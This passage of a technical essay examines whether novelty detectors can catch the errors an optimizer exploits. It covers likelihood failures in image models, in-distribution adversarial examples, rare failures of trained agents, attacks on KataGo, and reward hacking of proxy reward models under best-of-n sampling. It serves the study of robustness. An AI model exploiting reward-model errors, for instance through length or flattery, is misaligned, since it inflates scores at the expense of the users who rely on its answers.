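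The models' architecture seems to encourage this. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* shows that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that would suit almost any set of images. Changing the flow's layers can push it towards learning what the images depict. Models other than flows can have this bias too. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. Its likelihood score failed badly on photographs of textures but did reasonably well on photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist.

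Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a formula that accounts for much of this. When a model P_θ scores data from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood is

−KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

A detector needs to measure the KL divergence between the new data and the model. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the new data are and doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the training data have an entropy of 1,000 nats and the model fits them perfectly, so their average log-likelihood is −1,000. New data with a divergence of 500 nats but an entropy of only 300 have an average log-likelihood of −(500 + 300) = −800, so the model rates them as more likely than the training data. House numbers are less varied than CIFAR-10 photographs, which would explain why the failure occurs when a model is trained on the photographs and tested on house numbers,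 but not the reverse.

On this account even a perfect model could fail. Zhang and colleagues disagree, and attribute the failure to errors in the models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, so its true density should be zero and any positive density is a mistake. They admit that this assumption is untestable. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of the argument. They reason that if the supports of the two distributions did not overlap, the divergence between the house-number distribution and a perfect model would be infinite. For trained models it is finite, so poor fit may well be part of the problem.

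A very small error in the model can cause this. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of 10⁻⁶. If a slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, each familiar image falls to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each unfamiliar one rises to 10⁻⁶. The model now rates every unfamiliar image as more likely than every familiar one, yet the log-likelihood of familiar images has dropped by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are still familiar images. With just 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. Ordinary tests of a generative model would probably miss such an error, but a search that maximizes likelihood would select the unfamiliar images.

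A model can also fit the data poorly because it has the wrong shape. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. This happens, for instance, if half the data lie near −1 and half near 1.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, both to fit the training data and to assign lower density to outliers. It still assigned high likelihood to familiar images. The same architecture can therefore avoid the failure on particular outliers, but standard training doesn't produce a model that does.

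The main counter-evidence comes from typicality tests. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalizes the typical set into a test that works well on the usual image datasets, and concludes that the earlier failures are not unequivocal evidence of a badly calibrated model. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may succeed because they compensate for the model's errors. If a model wrongly gives outliers an unusually high likelihood, a test for unusual likelihoods will flag them, whatever the true distribution looks like.

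They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. Suppose each digit in a string of 100 is 1 with probability 75% and otherwise 0. Typical strings have about 75 ones. The string of all ones isn't typical, but it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones. Swapping one of those strings for the string of all ones gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. So the typical set's small size and high total probability alone can't justify treating the string of all ones as the anomaly.

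### Three repairs

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 flags a batch of inputs when

| average of −log p(x) − H |

is above a threshold, where H is the model's entropy, estimated from the training data. An unusually high likelihood therefore sets off the alarm just as an unusually low one does. With a false positive rate of about 1%, the test on a CIFAR-10 Glow model flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten.

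It did much worse on other data, flagging only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100 even with 150 images in each batch. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold could separate them reliably. Large batches are also of limited use to a guard that has to judge inputs one at a time.

A search can easily get past the test. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the test accepts any point about 31.6 from the origin, including one whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other coordinates are all zero. No real sample has a coordinate anywhere near that large. But a search that maximizes the first coordinate among the points the test accepts will pick almost exactly this point.

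Zhang and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, any detector that reduces each input to a single score does no better than random flagging against some other distribution. Many different inputs get the same score, so another distribution of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores as the training distribution. This is true even if the detector uses the exact density of the training distribution.

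Likelihood ratios are meant to remove the background from the score. Ren and colleagues train a second model on copies of the training data in which they randomly replace some of the letters or pixel values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys specific patterns but preserves overall statistics, so the second model learns mostly background. The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model, and a low value suggests novelty. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

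Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that ratios also help because the entropy of the new data appears in the average score of both models, so it cancels in the difference. Ratios solve the coordinate problem too, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In Serrà and colleagues' comparison of published results, the ratio method has an AUROC of 0.997 for digits against clothing and 0.912 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

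The drawback is that somebody has to choose the background, which Le Lan and Dinh note amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Ren and colleagues tuned their method on a separate set of outliers, which were grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number test and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA test. Ren and colleagues report that simulated outliers can also be used for tuning.

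Complexity correction uses an ordinary compression program as the background. Serrà and colleagues compute

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size of the image and both terms are in bits per dimension. The score is high when the trained model needs many more bits to describe an image than a general-purpose compressor does. The table gives their AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Its third column uses the distance of each image's log-likelihood from the average, a single-image form of the typicality test.

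| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Distance from average log-likelihood | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The correction helps in every row, but much less for CIFAR-100, which has photographs about as complex as those of CIFAR-10 and some similar classes. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535, and the correction lowered the AUROC on TinyImageNet, another varied set of photographs, from 0.642 to 0.589. Results also depend on the compressor. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with a compressor called FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

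Serrà and colleagues' comparison also includes an ensemble method, which lowers an input's score when several density models disagree about it. The method's published AUROC for house numbers is a perfect 1.000, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate its performance.

### Diffusion models, local dimension and learned features

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also supply likelihoods. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) still describes likelihood-based models as brittle at novelty detection. It applies the typicality test to a diffusion model, one image at a time, and reports significant gains on house numbers and single-colour images.

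Another fix uses local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an input can vary and still be plausible under the model. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes how this can identify high-likelihood inputs in regions with negligible probability. Suppose a two-dimensional model puts 99.9% of its probability in a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and the other 0.1% in a thin Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. The peak density of the thin Gaussian is about 1,000 times that of the broad one, though it produces only one sample in a thousand. A detector that checks the local dimension can flag points on the thin strip because they can vary in only one direction, whether the strip is a real feature of the data or an error in the model.

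Another approach is to measure density in learned features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of features from pretrained networks. The method performed on par with state-of-the-art detectors. They conclude that likelihood fails because of properties of image space and is not inherently flawed. Järve and colleagues designed a similar experiment with features from a ResNet-18 classifier to test whether the difficulty comes from the pixels or from density estimation itself.

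The best-supported explanation is that likelihoods computed from pixels mostly measure low-level simplicity. This fits the evidence that likelihood correlates strongly with compressed size, that the failure occurs in only one direction, that scores that subtract a background succeed, and that learned features work well. It is still unknown whether a perfect model of pixels would also fail. Zhang and colleagues' answer is plausible for datasets as different as house numbers and animals, but it depends on the true support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which nobody can observe.

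Learned features give density models better coordinates, but they also bring back the weakness of detectors built from a classifier. Li and colleagues point out that Mahalanobis distance already relies on a density model of learned features, with one Gaussian for each class. If a network's features for dogs look like its features for cats, even a perfect density model of those features would rate most dogs as familiar.

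## Can a search find failures on inputs that look like the training data?

A house number is out of place among photographs of animals, so a detector with a better density model or better features could reject it. These improvements would not help if the component fails on exactly the kind of input it was trained on. How often a search can find such failures depends partly on what "look like the training data" means, since the phrase can describe three different situations.

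An input that looks like the training data may lie inside the support, meaning that the process behind the training data could have produced it. A detector then has nothing unusual to find, unless the input comes from a sparse part of the distribution. The input may also lie outside the support while the detector's features fail to show this, as happened when a network trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks was given dogs. Better features could solve that problem. Or the input may look normal only to people. A search can change every pixel of a photograph by too little for anyone to see, and the result may still differ from anything a camera would produce.

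Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why these invisible changes work so well. Real data tend to lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs. A classifier can label every point on this surface correctly and still mislabel points just off it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images of one class form a surface of around 20 dimensions. The space of small colour photographs has 3,072, so a search has about 3,050 independent directions in which to leave the surface.

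Salvatore and colleagues also sampled images that an ordinary network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, and most look like noise to people. A detector could in principle catch both the noise and the subtly altered photographs, since both lie outside the training distribution. Failures on inputs inside the training distribution's support are a harder problem, and studying them requires data whose support is known.

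### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a classification problem from two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Half the data lie on each sphere, spread evenly over it, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

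The search started at a random point, moved it a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then rescaled it to put it back on its sphere, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. The rescaling kept the point within the support of the data distribution and its correct label unchanged. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was on average only 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

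The detectors described so far would be of little use here. The density is the same everywhere on the sphere, so a perfect density model gives an input the model gets wrong the same score as a training point. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't help either. About 25 million training points lie on the inner sphere, but in 500 dimensions the closest of them is typically more than 1.2 from a new random point. The detector has to accept points at that distance or it would reject nearly everything, and moving a point a further 0.18 usually changes the distance little.

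If somebody knew where the errors were, a detector could flag all of them with hardly any false alarms, because they are so rare. But countless other regions of the sphere are just as rare, and finding which one contains the errors requires the correct answers.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors have to be close to most points on the sphere unless they are extraordinarily rare. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, μ(E) the share of the sphere it covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest point in E. For any classifier that is right at least half the time, d(E) is at most roughly

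Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n is 500. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they are gathered in a single cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small patch whose edge is 78 degrees from the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share extends to within 6 degrees of the equator, where most of the points are, so even this arrangement leaves most points close to an error.

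Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the errors very slowly. Raising that distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, one with 29 million parameters, and the measured distances were all close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates. They conclude that, on the spheres, there is no hope of finding a characteristic that shows an error was produced by tampering, because most errors of any kind are close to a correctly classified point.

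The result has limits. The search found no errors in networks trained on spheres with 10 to 90 dimensions, although a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. One design also solved the problem completely. This "quadratic network" has an ellipsoid as its boundary, given by

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all the α's lie between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1, so the team could check it without a search. When they gave it new data throughout training, all 500 values were in that range.

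With only a million training examples, the same design had at least 325 of its 500 values outside the range, although its estimated error rate was no more than 10⁻¹¹. A random point is spread over all the coordinates, so values that are too high and values that are too low cancel out. But a search can shift the point towards coordinates where the values are too high. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore describe the spheres as under-sampled.

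### From spheres to photographs

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images yet lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So geometry doesn't force the errors to be that close, and better training could move them farther away without improving ordinary accuracy.

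Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined related theorems, which assume that each class is spread smoothly over the space of inputs. They estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. When they applied one of the theorems to these data, its lower bound on the chance of a nearby adversarial image was below zero, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

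Attacks became easier as image resolution increased. When resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel enough to fool a CLIP-based classifier on 90% of vegetable-seed photographs fell by a factor of ten. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks. Their attacks don't have to stay inside the support of the training distribution, so a novelty detector might catch some of the altered images.

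Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, removed this doubt by rendering their own images. They produced about 500,000 pictures from 3D models of objects in 11 categories, drawing the position and direction of the camera and lights at random from fixed ranges. Any picture with settings in those ranges is therefore inside the support of the training distribution. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified picture, tries nearby camera or light settings, and moves towards those that make the classifier do worse. It adds no noise to the pixels and needs no gradients.

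For a ResNet18 classifier, the search found an error in 71% of cases by moving the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range. Changing the lights produced an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Across seven network designs, the success rate was 45% to 86% for the camera and 25% to 65% for the lights. The team found no clear pattern in the camera positions or lighting conditions that produced errors, so a simple rule about which settings to avoid would not have helped.

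These classifiers were only 58% to 82% accurate on new pictures of the objects they had trained on. ResNet18 was wrong on a quarter of randomly drawn pictures, so it's much less surprising that an error was usually nearby than it was on the spheres. The experiment is good evidence that failures inside the support occur with complex images, but we can't infer much from it about how close they would be for a classifier with an error rate of one in a million.

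Madan and colleagues also used a model that generates new views to change the viewpoint of real ImageNet photographs, and found errors in ResNet18 and CLIP. They describe these images as only approximately in-distribution, because nobody can confirm that a generated view could have been in the training set. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) searched through the internal codes of realistic images and produced digits and small photographs that can look benign but the classifier gets wrong. The same caution applies to those images.

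### Rare failures of trained agents

An agent's errors can be harmful even if they are too rare for ordinary tests to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated car that should not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that should not fall over. They searched for failures by varying the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose, but only within the distribution the environment normally produces.

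Failures of a well-trained agent are too rare to learn from directly, so the team used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search then drew many ordinary starting conditions, picked the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and ran the agent from there. If the agent did not fail, the search drew a new set.

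| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The figures are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more episodes than the team used to train it. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. A cruder search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the humanoid agents because that agent had learned to handle those cases.

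Every starting condition here was ordinary in the sense that the environment produces it on its own. There is no general reason to expect a novelty detector that checked the humanoid's starting pose to flag it. A detector that monitored the whole episode might flag something unusual as the humanoid lost its balance, but perhaps too late to prevent the fall.

### Go programs that lose from legal positions

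KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns mainly by playing against itself, has a weakness that is harder to classify. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how a program trained specifically to beat KataGo learned to draw it into a "cyclic" formation. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo doesn't defend them until it's too late.

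The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions for each move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand. Yet the attacking program is generally so weak that amateurs can easily beat it.

All the moves are legal, and self-play can in principle reach the resulting positions, so by a strict definition they are within the support of the training distribution. But cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo had little data to learn about them. The positions are therefore unlike most of the training data, and a detector with the right features might have flagged them. It would have a better chance if it compared whole series of games with self-play, because a cyclic group in game after game is much stranger than one in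 a single game.

Later results make unfamiliarity a less complete explanation for KataGo's losses. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started about 0.1% of the program's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. *Early adversarial training* reports that the updated program beat the original attacker but lost to a retrained version. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a cyclic attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, and that another won 56% against the May 2024 network when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. By then cyclic groups were a regular part of the training data. However, the later attack used larger groups with a different shape, so one could still argue that these were new to KataGo in the way that mattered.

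*Positional adversarial training* describes a different attack that made the December 2023 network give away two stones for no apparent reason. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched only 512 positions per move. These results show that after a network has been trained on one kind of failure, a search can still find another. They date from 2024 and do not show how current Go programs would perform.

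### When the search wants a high score

In all these experiments, the search was designed to find failures. Gilmer and colleagues' search used the correct label to increase the loss, and the Go program's goal was to beat KataGo. An ordinary optimizer searches for a high score instead. If the proxy were a classifier's confidence that a point is on the inner sphere, a search over both spheres would not need errors, because it could choose a point on the inner sphere. Errors become useful to the search when good inputs are rare, hard to obtain or unavailable.

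Molecule design is often like this. Suppose a chemist trains a model to predict which molecules bind to a protein, then searches a million candidates built from the same fragments as the training molecules. Only 1,000 of them bind. If the model gives a high score to 99% of those and to 0.5% of the rest, it classifies 99.5% of the candidates correctly. But the high scores go to 990 molecules that bind and 4,995 that don't, so about five in six high-scoring molecules are failures.

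A novelty detector has no basis for rejecting the 4,995 molecules, because they consist of familiar fragments in familiar arrangements and differ from the others only in how they bind. Laboratory tests would identify them, and a second model trained on separate measurements might catch some. A search that can also assemble molecules unlike the training data may exploit the model's errors on those too, and a detector is more useful there.

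### More data, fewer errors and weaker searches

A detector that scores inputs only by how closely they resemble the training data can't distinguish a failure from an acceptable input that resembles the data equally well. Addressing such failures requires improving the component, checking its answers independently, or limiting the search.

More data can remove the errors entirely, as it did for the quadratic network, but the amount needed may be enormous. Madan and colleagues tested this on a simpler problem than the spheres. In one class every coordinate lies between −10 and 10, and in the other every coordinate lies between 20 and 40, so any single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. Networks with more than 99% accuracy still had errors near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the data required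 about a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million examples weren't enough.

In the 100-dimensional version, the team retrained the network after adding 20,000 errors found by the search to its 100,000 training examples, but the search still succeeded every time. They explain that errors inside the training distribution are just more data from that distribution, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger. Even with enough data, robustness could depend on the random initial weights. A 20-dimensional network that had become robust stayed fairly robust when the team retrained it on new data, but the search's success rate rose to 99% when they changed those weights.

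Theory doesn't give a simple rule about model size either. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks that leave the true label unchanged. In its model, one measure of error under attack increases as the classifier gains parameters relative to the complexity of the data, while another can rise or fall depending on the number of examples.

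Lower error rates leave fewer failures for any search to find, and some training methods also move the remaining errors further away. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those more resistant to small adversarial changes were confident about a much narrower range of images. Even so, the images that the most robust networks confidently assigned to a class varied in about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. Random samples from this range looked like the right object in only a few classes.

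A real optimizer may search too weakly to find rare errors. For a planner that compares a few hundred random options, an error rate below one in 10 million is reassuring, although common errors can still accumulate when it picks the best option. But as the spheres example showed, finding rare errors depends more on how well the search is guided than on how many inputs it tries.

A search can be guided toward failures even when the component's gradients are withheld, since neither CMA-Search nor Uesato and colleagues' method uses them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another method, MADRID, that finds situations in which game-playing agents fail. It doesn't use gradients either, and it avoids the computation of training an opponent.

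Defences can still increase the computation a search needs. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks on defended Go programs took more computing power to train than the original one. Letting the component do more computation can also help. *Iterated adversarial training* describes an attack that won 81% of games when the defending program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

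## How much error can picking the best of many ordinary candidates collect?

Most of the searches so far moved an input step by step towards an error. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler search that collects errors without any steering. It draws n answers to a prompt from an unchanged language model (the generator), scores each one with a reward model, and keeps the answer with the highest score. Because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the generator, a novelty detector fitted to the generator's output with a 1% false positive rate flags about 1% of them. It flags the winner more often than that only if unfamiliar answers tend to get high scores.

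The winner's score is still misleading, because picking the highest score favours candidates that the reward model overrates. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), in which the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

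### A thousand candidates

Suppose each candidate's true quality and the proxy's error are independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 proxy scores averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winner's score on average, about 2.29. Selecting on true quality would give a winner with an average quality of 3.24.

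The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the n errors, and a short argument limits how large that is on average. Let the errors e₁ to eₙ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let M be the largest. For any positive λ,

exp(λ E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ E[exp(λe₁)] + … + E[exp(λeₙ)] = n exp(λ²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (log n)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log n)/σ, so

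E[M] ≤ σ√(2 log n)

For 1,000 candidates and σ = 1 the limit is 3.72, and for a million it is only 5.26. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this argument to language-model judges. The errors don't have to be independent or exactly normal, as long as their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Averaging several judges' scores lowers σ, but it doesn't reduce errors that the judges share. If a search chooses later candidates based on earlier scores, the limit holds only if the errors still meet the same condition on their tails, given all the earlier candidates and scores.

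In this example, candidates with a proxy score of s have an average quality of s/2, however high s is, so the average quality of the selected candidate rises with n. If the error's standard deviation were 3, average quality would be only s/10, but it would still rise with n.

The winner's average true quality stops rising with n if the highest scores consist mostly of error. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a dud, with a true quality of −5 and a proxy score of 10, and the rest are as before. The winner's average quality is 1.03 for n = 10 and 1.27 for n = 50. For n = 1,000 it is −2.3, because there is a 63% chance that the candidates include a dud, which then wins. Heavy-tailed errors can also dominate the highest scores, and a KL penalty does not always prevent this.

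### Testing one winner or a batch

Although each candidate is ordinary, the winners taken together are not. Rank the generator's possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner is below u only if all n candidates are, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Without selection the density would be 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winners. Since log u averages −1/n, this is

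log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Ties between scores can only make it smaller. Half of all winners come from the top 0.07% of the generator's answers by score.

A detector that flagged scores in the top 1% would catch nearly every winner, but it would reject the good answers along with the bad. Selection changes other properties less. Suppose an answer's length has a correlation of 0.3 with its proxy score, and both are normally distributed. The winners are then, on average, 0.97 standard deviations longer than ordinary answers. About one in six ordinary answers is longer than that, so a single winner of that length is not unusual. But the average length of 100 ordinary answers has a standard deviation only one-tenth as large, so the average length of 100 winners is almost ten of these smaller standard deviations above normal. The typicality test for images benefited from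 larger batches in the same way.

A batch test could therefore show which properties the reward model scores highly, such as length, formatting or flattery, by comparing the selected answers with answers drawn without selection. It can't show whether the difference is harmful, because a batch of better answers also differs from the generator's usual output. In the worked example, the winners' true quality is 2.29 standard deviations above average.

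Somebody has to judge the quality of some winners directly to find out how much of the score is error. If the judgements are accurate, 25 winners are enough to estimate the average error of 2.29 to within about 0.3. Like any batch test, this comes too late to stop an individual harmful answer.

### Measured rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for experiments on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality takes a great many human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label the data for training smaller proxy reward models, and to measure how quality changed when they optimized against those proxies. Overoptimization occurred with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the gold reward as rising like the square root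 of the KL divergence and then declining. The worked example with normal errors reproduces the rise, since quality grows roughly like √(log n) and the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, but reproducing the decline requires something like the duds.

Khalaf and colleagues work out where the decline begins. Increasing n slightly makes a candidate more likely to win if its position u is above e^(−1/n), and less likely otherwise. For n = 1,000 the threshold is 0.999, so whether further search helps depends on how the top 0.1% of candidates compare with those just below them, a comparison that a reward model's average accuracy barely reflects.

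They also state a theorem that, whatever the true reward, the winner's average quality changes direction at most once as n increases. This seems too strong. Suppose true quality is 1 for positions from 0.9 to 0.999 and again above 0.99999, and 0 elsewhere. The winner's average quality then rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.95 at n = 50, falls to 0.10 at n = 10,000 and rises to almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

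In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the proxy matched the true reward on most of 60,000 answers to a single prompt but was inversely related to it at the top of the range. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a softer version, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, the softer version with a well-chosen λ gained about 10% in true reward from around n = 50. Choosing λ or n by their method requires true rewards for a sample of answers. A developer who has those can stop before quality falls, without measuring novelty.

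### Guarantees that do not assume normal errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only a limit on the reward model's average squared error, ε², over the generator's answers. Once n is large enough, the winner falls short of a better policy's answers by at most a constant times

R C log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

R is the maximum reward. C is high if the better policy relies on answers that the generator rarely gives. The first term falls as n grows, because more candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. The average squared error among winners can therefore be as high as nε², which allows an average error of up to ε√n.

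With ε = 1 and n = 1,000, the second term is 31.6, while the limit for normal errors is 3.72. They differ because errors with the same ε can be distributed differently. For example, a proxy that is wrong by 31.6 on one candidate in a thousand and exactly right on the others also has ε = 1. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss does grow like ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

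The same factor of n also limits how often best-of-n selects a rare answer. An answer that the generator produces once in a billion tries has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being selected from 1,000 samples, however much the reward model overrates it.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff. A candidate with an absurdly high reward then has a limited advantage but is not certain to be chosen. For a fixed setting of the method's caution parameter, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. However, the best setting depends on C and ε, which developers may not know.

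They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, picking the best of 8,192 answers gave an accuracy 5.6% below that of an unselected answer. The alternative, with its parameter tuned, was 0.9% above, within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, plain best-of-n gained 13.1% and the alternative 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant, and the alternative helped most clearly when the reward model was poor.

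The size of the errors is also hard to certify from data. Afrin and Shihab tried on GSM8K with 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling uncertainty was about 0.61, so the guarantee was useless. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require around 100,000 pairs.

### Penalizing answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model

A novelty penalty can still improve best-of-n. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, take the reward model's internal features for an answer and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The training data are up to 5,000 of the generator's own answers to GSM8K training problems. When choosing among new candidates, their method computes

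reward − λ × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

and keeps the answer with the highest result. They call the method caution because it reverses a technique called curiosity, in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching states where its predictions fail.

Yu and colleagues tested it with up to 512 candidates per problem, generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

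| Task | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the decline on every task. But on the two tasks that were new to the predictor, ignoring the reward altogether worked best, and the combined score still lost 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. The right balance between reward and penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on the task.

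A novelty penalty can help even when every candidate is an ordinary sample, because it only has to be larger, on average, for candidates that the reward model overrates. In the worked example, suppose a detector measures the size of each candidate's error but not its direction. Subtracting that size from the proxy score cancels every overestimate and doubles every underestimate. About 500 of the 1,000 candidates are overestimates, and their scores now equal their true quality. The winner's average quality is then at least that of the best of 500, or about 3.0, compared with 2.29 without the penalty.

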